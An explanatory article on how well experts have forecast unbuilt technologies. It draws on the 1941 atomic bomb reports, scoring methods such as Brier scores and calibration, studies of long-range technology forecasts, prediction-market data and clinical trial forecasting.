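# How accurate are expert judgments about technologies that have not yet been built?

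## What is an expert judgment about an unbuilt technology, and how is its accuracy measured?

An expert judgment about an unbuilt technology is a forecast by someone with professional knowledge of the subject. The forecast concerns a device, treatment or system that does not yet exist in the form under discussion, although its parts or a prototype may exist. Governments, companies and laboratories use these judgments when they must commit money or accept a risk before anyone can run the decisive test. Researchers measure the accuracy of these judgments by comparing recorded forecasts with what happened later.

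One such judgment came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) under the physicist Arthur Compton, which reported on 6 November 1941 on whether uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could make a bomb. Nobody yet had a pure sample to measure. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, forwarded the report to President Franklin Roosevelt on 27 November. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt's handwritten "OK" came back on 19 January 1942. His approval rested on a forecast, because there was no bomb to inspect. The Department of Energy also cautions that no single decision created the bomb project, and Bush had started organising it before the note arrived.

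### Five kinds of judgment

Decision-makers ask experts five questions about an unbuilt technology: whether it will work, when it will arrive, what it will cost, how well it will perform and how it will fail. Compton's committee answered all five questions.

The committee judged that a fission bomb would work, and called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It thought the bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and would release energy equal to about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram, which implies a yield of 600 to 30,000 tons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions* gives 15,000 tons for the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The committee expected bombs in significant quantity within three or four years. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, three years and eight months later.

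The committee greatly underestimated the cost. It expected a plant to separate the uranium to cost $50–100 million and everything else to cost about $30 million. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that total includes running costs and a plutonium works that the committee had not priced. Even so, the three uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1 billion to build and run, ten times the committee's upper figure for one plant.

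The committee also noted that a stray neutron might start the chain reaction before the pieces of uranium had come fully together, making the bomb fizzle. For a 7-kilogram bomb, the designers might have only two ten-thousandths of a second to join the pieces. The committee recorded that some theorists thought the danger was much smaller.

So the same panel, in the same document, was right about the date and far off on the cost. A good answer to one of the five questions is weak evidence that the answer to another will be good. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a similar split in energy research, where experts have been poor at directly estimating the future costs of young technologies but can reliably rate how complex a design is.

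Another panel can also reach a different answer from much the same physics. In its July report, Britain's MAUD Committee (1941) expected material for a first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose, a date that proved well over a year too early.

Many of these judgments depend on a condition, which makes them harder to check later. The American estimate of three or four years assumed "all possible effort". If Roosevelt had refused the money, the estimate would have been neither right nor wrong. Modern studies often include such conditions on purpose. *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* reports estimates by 30 American and 30 European specialists of the cost and performance of future reactors under several levels of government research spending. At most one of those levels will occur, so nobody can ever check the estimates for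 the others.

### From idea to mass production

An unbuilt technology can be at any of several stages of development, and experts have much more evidence at some stages than at others. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, sets out an eleven-step readiness scale in *Innovation Gaps*. The table groups these steps into four stages.

| Stage | IEA steps | What exists | What experts must still forecast |
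|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1–3 | Basic principles and a concept | Whether it works at all |
| Prototype | 4–6 | Test versions, eventually at full scale | Whether it works outside the test |
| First-of-a-kind system | 7–8 | A demonstration, then one full-scale unit in final form | Reliability, and the cost of the next unit |
| Mass production | 9–11 | Units on sale, then steady growth | How far costs fall and how fast buyers come |

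A battery that works on a laboratory bench is therefore still an unbuilt technology if the question is about a factory that makes a million of them. The atomic bomb was near the top of the table in 1941, and it could not go through all the usual stages of testing because, as the MAUD Committee complained, the main principle "cannot be tested on a small scale". According to F. G. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, the American managers then skipped pilot plants altogether and fixed the designs of full-scale factories before research on the processes was finished. Shutdowns and prolonged troubleshooting followed.

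Most technologies advance through the stages in the table slowly. In the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 40% of almost 400 energy designs and components that were not yet on the market had advanced at least one stage since 2020. Only 3% of the technologies that the agency tracks advanced two stages in five years. The agency uses broad stages for this count, so a move from large prototype to demonstration, for example, is one stage. Many current forecasts concern the step to a first-of-a-kind system. The IEA's *Races to First in Energy Innovation* follows 19 such milestones, and the agency thinks several could be reached by 2030.

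### How researchers collect judgments

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as numbers, usually probabilities or ranges. In its most intensive form, an analyst interviews one expert at a time. The engineer Granger Morgan demonstrates this in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* by asking a colleague about the drive to the airport. Morgan first asks for the longest time it could take. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a trip of 60 and settles on 65. Morgan then asks for the shortest time (25 to 30 minutes) and the chances of various times in between, such as arriving in under an hour (98%). Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start from a favoured number adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Together, the answers give a full probability distribution. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University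 used a similar approach to interview designers of small nuclear reactors, giving them detailed scenarios and pressing them to justify their figures. Interviews take time, so panels are small. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that the current advice is to use four to ten people.

The Delphi method lets experts influence one another without meeting. It was developed at RAND, an American research organisation, and *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) sets out its rules. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, such as the median, and members may then revise their own. After several rounds, the organisers take a statistic of the final answers as the group's view. Anonymity is meant to stop the most talkative or senior person from dominating. In 1968 RAND tested the method on groups of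 Californian students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, the anonymous rounds made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. However, the test asked students about facts already in print, which is very different from asking engineers about machines that have not been built.

A survey sends the same questions once to a larger group, with no interviewer to push back and no second round. It is cheap and shows how widely a field disagrees. Hanea and colleagues report, from simulations and experiments, that an average over five to twelve experts is already fairly robust and that adding more people contributes very little. If each respondent names a single date, the spread of dates measures their disagreement, though readers may mistake it for their uncertainty. Ten people may all answer "2040"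 while each would allow for twenty years either way. For this sort of reason, Hanea and colleagues recommend asking every expert for a distribution.

In a forecasting tournament, many people or methods compete on the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tournaments, which gave rise to the term superforecaster, meaning a person chosen for a record of accurate forecasts rather than for knowledge of the subject. Tournaments produce the cleanest evidence of accuracy, but mostly over short periods. Most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead (Luke Muehlhauser, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). An earlier Tetlock study included questions about events up to 25 years away, but the results he published in 2005 covered mainly the first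 five years.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it contains a number and someone can establish what happened. Forecasters call a question whose outcome is known a resolved question. Verbal forecasts contain no number, and their wording is vaguer than most people suppose. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science board put numbers on the word "likely". The lowest probability they thought the word could cover varied among them by a factor of about ten thousand.

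Suppose, then, that a forecaster gives each of ten prototypes an 80% chance of working, and four of them work. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Here the forecaster said 80% and the world delivered 40%, so calibration is poor. Bad luck is an unlikely excuse: if every prototype really had an independent 80% chance, four or fewer successes would turn up less than 1% of the time. (If all ten shared a faulty component the outcomes would not be independent, and the evidence against the forecaster would be weaker.)

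The Brier score puts a single figure on the gap. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. The table scores the forecaster above and three others on the same ten prototypes.

| Forecast | Squared gap for each of 4 successes | Squared gap for each of 6 failures | Brier score |
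|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every prototype | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% for every prototype | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% for every prototype | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 70% for the four that work, 20% for the rest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The confident forecaster scores worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% for every prototype. Saying 40% for every prototype is perfectly calibrated but scores barely better than 50%, because it does not distinguish good prototypes from bad ones. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecaster in the last row has this ability and scores far better than the others, despite mediocre calibration (the "70%" prototypes all worked, and the "20%" ones all failed). Discrimination matters more to a funder choosing which prototype to back, while calibration matters more to an official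 deciding how much to set aside for failures.

Experts usually estimate costs, dates and performance as ranges, and the accuracy of those ranges is measured by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. If an expert gives twenty ranges and claims 90% confidence in each, about eighteen should contain the true value, though chance alone will often lower that to seventeen or sixteen. A well-calibrated expert would get fifteen or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a count that low is a fair sign that the ranges are too narrow. Ranges usually are too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in which true values fell outside people's 98% ranges much more than 2% of the time. Physicists made the same mistake with the speed of light. For more than two decades, the error bars on its recommended value excluded what is now the best measurement.

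An expert can always increase coverage by giving wider ranges. The 1941 committee's range of 2 to 100 kilograms was likely to contain the true value, but it would have been little help to anyone deciding how large a separation plant to build. Coverage therefore needs to be considered alongside the width of the ranges. Some elicitation methods, notably Roger Cooke's, weight experts by how well they do on both measures.

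These scores all also depend on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can look impressively calibrated by giving 50% to the toss of a fair coin. To show skill, experts must therefore beat a baseline forecast, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". The IEA's figures provide one. If only 3% of energy technologies move up two stages in five years, a person who always answers "it won't" will be right 97% of the time without knowing any engineering. Saying 3% every time would earn a Brier score of about 0.03. An expert who scored 0.05 on those questions would have a much better score than the forecasters in the table above, but a worse one than the rule. For costs, a common baseline is the learning curve, a regular fall in cost as cumulative production grows.

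### Why famous wrong predictions prove little

Books and websites that collect experts' failed predictions, such as confident claims that some machine would never fly or never sell, are nearly useless as evidence of expert accuracy because their compilers picked the entries for being wrong. If a perfectly calibrated expert makes 1,000 forecasts at 95% confidence, 50 of them will fail. A book that printed only those 50 would make the expert look unreliable.

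Lists of successful forecasts have the same defect. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible cite a few prescient examples, while people who think it is hopeless cite a few disasters. The same caution applies to the atomic bomb reports, which are famous because the bomb worked. They illustrate what an expert judgment looks like, but we can't use them to determine how far to trust the next one.

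Few of the famous remarks included a probability, either. "It will never work" might express 99% confidence or 70%, and if the technology does work, the 99% forecast should score much worse. Other forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else would have counted.

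A fair test scores every forecast in a complete set recorded before the outcomes were known. Muehlhauser looked for such sets among forecasts of ten years or more and found serious gaps in all the existing evaluations. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, hardly any included the forecaster's level of confidence, and most had no baseline for comparison.

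## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Researchers who scored large collections of old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a success. Forecasts about computing and communication have repeatedly come true more often than forecasts about most other technologies.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

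The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. The book drew on five years of material from the staff of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) revisited the list after the century ended. Eight judges from industry and universities independently rated every item on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 items passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

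Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computers and communication, but below about 50% were right in the other fields, which included aerospace, defence, materials and health. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

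A score of 45% is a bad result only if Kahn and Wiener expected to do better, and it seems they did. They wrote that responsible people thought each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they themselves probably agreed for 90% to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive on time. A second list in the book supports this reading. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered the first hundred more likely than that, they gave each one a probability above 83%.

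On that reading the forecasts were very poor. Giving 90% to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, produces a Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which each innovation had a 65% to 90% chance, and finds Kahn and Wiener still overconfident. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to square with the list. The 45% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the judges differed greatly in how many items they counted as having happened. They disagreed most about loosely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

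Older predictions did about as badly. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better or worse than predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

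Wise found that forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and that their knowledge of the particular subject was unrelated to it. This is some evidence against relying on domain experts, but it is not conclusive, because specialists may have attempted harder predictions than laypeople did. A simple comparison of hit rates would not account for that difference.

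### Whether a technology arrives, and when

Much of the difficulty is in predicting when a technology will arrive. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) tested whether nine attributes of forecasts influenced their accuracy. Only the forecaster's method and how far ahead the forecast was had a statistically significant influence.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. The drop is worse than it looks, because this rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A five-year forecast has to be right to within eighteen months, while a fifteen-year forecast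 can miss by four and a half years.

Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye et al. conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have corrected the errors.

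The experts and the trend-fitters may have been forecasting quite different events, so an organisation would not necessarily get better dates by replacing its experts with trend lines. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about this whole literature, saying that it is hard to tell which factor caused a difference in accuracy when methods are not randomly assigned to forecasters.

In a follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Fye's co-author Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and two NASA outlooks. Trend analyses were again more accurate than expert opinion, but this time there was no detectable difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty. The two studies do not strictly conflict, because Fye's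 team found a drop in accuracy between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, and Mullins included nothing shorter than ten years. The subjects also differed, since the later study covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology.

Mullins could establish what had happened for only 57% of the usable forecasts. Time or good data was lacking for the rest, and nobody knows whether they were equally accurate. Mullins also reports that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. Most of this work lacks such a baseline comparison, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find its model of an uninformed guess convincing, or the one in Fye's paper.

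TechCast, a forecasting project, reports much smaller errors in timing. It asks experts when each technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and its ten-year forecasts have reportedly missed by only about one to three years. Kott and Perconti note that experts apparently also judged when adoption had reached 30%. If so, the same kind of people made the forecasts and judged their accuracy.

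### The Delphi panels

The 16 documents Mullins used include Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (RAND, 1964), an early and much-copied use of the Delphi method. Its forecasts show why an accuracy percentage for such a study would mean little. Muehlhauser quotes one forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet may qualify if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions. The panel also expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 and "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, and a scorer could reasonably mark either prediction right or wrong.

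A smaller Delphi study from 1981 is easier to score. Its panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, assessors found that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were correct, according to Kott and Perconti. Random guessing would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time. So the panel probably did better than guessing, but 18 predictions in one area of medicine are weak evidence that the method works in general.

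### How a scoring rule produces a high score

Kott and Perconti, who were senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, produced the 76% figure themselves. They looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and settled on five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a set of Army studies and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements about ground warfare from these sources, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements within their expertise from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and each statement received at least four scores. Where the scores diverged, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving special weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The final scores for the statements averaged 0.76.

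A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally, whether or not any army had bought it. This rule sensibly separates technical progress from politics and budgets, but it is easier to satisfy than one that requires adoption. The table applies the two main scoring rules to an imaginary forecast, made in 2000, that some device would be on sale in 2020.

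| What happens | Fye et al.'s rule | Kott and Perconti's rule |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in 2008 | Failure: too early | Success |
| On sale in 2016 | Success | Success |
| First built and sold in 2025 | Success | Failure |
| Never built, though research continues | Failure | Failure |

Neither rule is always more lenient. A planner who needs to know when to start buying would care about the 2008 miss, while one deciding which research to fund might not. Kott and Perconti also found, by a more generous standard, that 72 of the 81 statements (89%) pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still being funded. That standard is loose enough that most forecasts of commercial fusion power since the 1950s would arguably count as correct.

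Other choices also affected the 0.76. Some of the original forecasts said only that a technology might be possible if research went well. Kott and Perconti rewrote these as predictions that it would be available, so the score doesn't measure whether the forecasters were doubtful about the right technologies. The list also includes some forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others expected a combat aircraft to carry a high-power laser able to destroy another aircraft, so at least one of these predictions had to be wrong.

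The two authors consider another gap more serious. They counted predicted technologies that did not appear, but not technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them. For an army, failing to predict a technology can be more dangerous than predicting one that does not appear.

Comparisons within the study are more reliable than its overall score, because the same judges applied the same rule throughout. The 38 statements about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright's much older list showed the same split, and Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the three teams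 used different rules and judged different forecasts.

### A million questions from online platforms

None of these studies had many stated probabilities, but online forecasting platforms collect large numbers of them. In October 2026, a Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract of an earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, describes much the same data. Three of the platforms, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%. On the fourth, Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly and compete for reputation.

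The forecasts covered twelve subject areas and ranged from hours to years ahead. On average they were very well calibrated. Events with a forecast of *p*% "occurred approximately *p*% of the time", according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy improved after that mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

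Technology was one of the exceptions. The platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of election events. An average over a million questions can hide errors like these because overestimates in one subject offset underestimates in another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a separate study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that calibration varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades. It warns against treating raw market prices as "context-free probabilities".

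The PNAS result is limited evidence about experts, because platform forecasts combine estimates from anyone who takes part, whatever they know about the subject. Participants can also revise their estimates as news arrives, whereas a panel advising on a reactor or a rocket usually reports once. Platform questions need a clear outcome and a deadline, so they suit a product launch next spring better than a machine that nobody knows how to build. The overestimation of technology is still a reason for caution, since it appeared among people who had money or reputation at stake. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions, is closer to a test of experts.

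### Why early scoring flatters the cautious

Scoring forecasts before all their deadlines have passed can give the wrong answer even with perfect records, as *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by 2040. If it happens in 2028, the scorer can record a "yes" at once, but the scorer can't record a "no" until 2040. Until then, the resolved questions include the events that happened early and none of the failures.

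Suppose that at the start of 2021 forecasters give each of 100 technologies a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, and that 40 do arrive, two each year. At the end of 2030, a researcher finds 20 resolved questions, all answered yes, because none can be answered no before the 2040 deadline. The researcher adds 100 other questions on which the same forecasters also said 40%, but with a deadline of 2030. Of those events, 40 happened and 60 did not. The combined set has 60 successes in 120 resolved questions, so events given a 40% chance seem to happen 50% of the time, and perfectly calibrated forecasters look too cautious.

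Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each, but the forecasts still looked too low until the last deadline had passed. In real data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines still to come, yet including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known, corrects this bias. Metaculus adjusts for it in its public track record.

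Albright avoided the problem by waiting until after 2000. Kott and Perconti published in 2018, two years before their forecasts fell due, but their judges marked missing technologies as failures. This has the opposite effect and would make the forecasters look slightly worse than they were. Early scoring would normally make a platform look too cautious about new technology, but Gilead's team found overestimation in the PNAS study. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain the overestimation, although it could have hidden part of it.

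### Is half right good or bad?

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, partly because of vague wording and missing probabilities. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast, for example, predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check those forecasts.

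The best-designed long-range questions come from Tetlock's early work on political experts, but they don't test forecasts about technology. The questions from 1988 and 1997 that his team revisited in *Long range subjective probability* are about national borders and which states have nuclear weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, then Muehlhauser's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). To help judge whether forecasts about advanced AI deserved to be taken seriously, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three were famous for their fiction, so they had not been selected for the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, mostly for thirty years ahead or more. Asimov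 and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel and that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold. He had elsewhere predicted that the common cold would be conquered.

Karnofsky called the three collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless, and argued that people who study a question carefully should do better than novelists writing off the cuff. That is plausible, but Arb's scores can't show whether it is true, and Wise's finding about expertise counts against it. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu examined a different sample, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and judged the record far more harshly. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Luu's verdict as "overall quite bad."

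The two sides disagree less about the hit rates than about how hard the predictions were. Being right half the time would be remarkable for someone picking which of the IEA's energy technologies would advance two stages in five years, since only 3% did, but it would show no skill on predictions with even odds. Arb tried to account for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), but its raters had the disadvantage of knowing the outcomes. A 1964 poll of informed people would have been a much better guide to how surprising Asimov's predictions were, but nobody took one.

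## How well do medical researchers predict treatments that have not been tested?

Medicine has much of what the old collections of technology forecasts lack, including clear outcomes and good baselines. Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers usually enter it in a public register, stating what they will measure, how many patients they want and when they expect to finish. A researcher who collects probabilities then can score them a few years later with little argument about what counts as success. Baselines are available because companies and regulators have tested thousands of drugs and analysts have counted how many pass each stage.

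Unlike an unbuilt machine, a new drug already exists when its trial begins. Chemists can describe the molecule exactly, but nobody knows what it will do in patients. Engineers can alter a disappointing prototype and try again, whereas investigators are largely committed to the drug, dose and type of patient they chose at the start. Medical forecasts are therefore a good test of whether experts can tell if something will work, but they provide much less evidence about whether experts can foresee problems in building it.

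### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the principal investigators (the people in charge) of 4,443 new trials registered between 2013 and 2017 to ask for forecasts. The 740 who replied each gave three probabilities: that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main measure (the primary outcome), that it would recruit the planned number of patients, and that it would close by the planned date. By June 2019, the team could check 104 forecasts of the primary outcome, 281 of recruitment and 536 of closure.

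| | Primary outcome | Full recruitment | On-time closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened, all trials | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| How often it happened when the forecast was above 50% | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from always giving the historical rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The success rates of 43.3%, 42.7% and 13.4% cover every trial that the team could check. The rates of 56%, 48% and 14% cover only trials whose investigators thought success more likely than not, so they show how often optimistic investigators were right. These optimists made up 59%, 84% and 79% of the investigators. The paper also gives their share as 72%, 90% and 87%, which fits the same counts if one excludes investigators who answered exactly 50%.

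The investigators scored no better on the primary outcome than someone who always says 50%, and much worse than that on recruitment and closure. Historically, 27.3% of comparable trials had closed on time. Giving that figure for every trial would have scored 0.14, compared with the investigators' 0.52 (lower is better).

However, the investigators had some ability to tell which treatments would succeed. Benjamin and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1. The investigators reached 0.77 on the primary outcome (0.76 in the paper's abstract), but only 0.64 on recruitment and 0.55 on closure.

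Of the 61 trials whose investigators expected a positive result, about 34 had one. Of the other 43, only about 11 did. Replacing every optimistic forecast with 56% and every other forecast with 26% would have improved the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22. Those percentages come from the trials' own results, but the improvement suggests that a funder could learn something from how investigators rank their chances while ignoring the probabilities they give. Investigators' forecasts about finishing on time were not similarly informative. About 11% of those who gave themselves a 50% chance or less finished on time, compared with 14% of those who gave themselves a higher chance.

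Many answers were also too extreme given how trials work. Researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, if it is real. Even an investigator who is certain that such a treatment works should therefore rarely put the chance of a positive result above 80%, yet 22% of investigators put it at 90% or more.

One in six investigators answered the survey, which took five minutes and offered no reward for accuracy. Some of them may have felt they should sound confident about their own project. However, Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with good results were more likely to have reported them by 2019, which would make the investigators look more realistic than they were.

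### Specialists forecasting other people's trials

Attachment to their own projects does not seem to be the whole problem, because outsiders also forecast poorly. In an earlier study, 137 oncologists who specialised in genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer each forecast the primary outcomes of five randomised trials then under way in their specialty. The average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so as a group they were not too optimistic. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. Their AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Their average Brier score of 0.29 was better than picking probabilities at random (0.33), but worse than always saying 50% (0.25) and much worse than an algorithm based on past success rates (0.19). Pooling their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not make it easier to tell which trials would succeed.

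Experts did better in a later test. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practised on five completed trials and were told how accurate they had been. The practice made no detectable difference, but both groups did better than a rule of always predicting 50%, with Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22. Their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, and their calibration was good.

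It is unclear why the two groups of cancer specialists did so differently. They forecast trials for different cancers, and both exercises covered few trials. Even a thousand forecasts of 25 trials can be checked against only 25 outcomes, so two or three surprises could change the scores considerably. *Predicting clinical trial results* (Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, 2023) reviewed five such studies, several of them by the reviewers themselves. It concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, but that their forecasts often contain some information about which trials will succeed, especially when combined.

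The results of randomised trials are also unusually hard to predict. London and Kimmelman (2015), in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, explain that research ethics permit such trials only where experts are uncertain which treatment is better. If specialists could reliably predict the better treatment, it would be hard to justify giving half the patients the worse one. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Medical research*, found that over several decades new treatments had beaten standard ones just over half the time, about what one would expect if researchers did not know in advance which treatment was better.

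Doctors can do considerably better on familiar questions. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists predicted how long 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer would live. Half of the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's middle estimate. The oncologists also gave survival times for the worst-off and best-off tenths of similar patients, and 73% of patients fell between the two. Perfect calibration would have produced 80%. The predictions for individual patients were still imprecise. These oncologists had seen many such patients before, whereas researchers judging an untested drug have no earlier patients on it to learn from.

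### Judging laboratory evidence

Before a drug is first tested in patients, someone must judge whether the laboratory results are strong enough to justify it. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, tested this judgment in 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees. The researchers considered six mouse experiments from leading journals that independent laboratories were repeating for the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as before. Five of the repeats had results by 2017, and none found a statistically significant effect or one as large as the original. The researchers' Brier score for statistical significance was 0.55.

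Expertise helped a little in some respects. On the experiments that both groups forecast, experienced researchers scored 0.43 for predicting significance and trainees scored 0.51 (lower is better). Both groups scored 0.25 for predicting the size of the effect. Researchers with more influential publications were more accurate. Specialists in an experiment's exact topic did slightly worse on it than other researchers (0.61 against 0.52), though that gap could be due to chance. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

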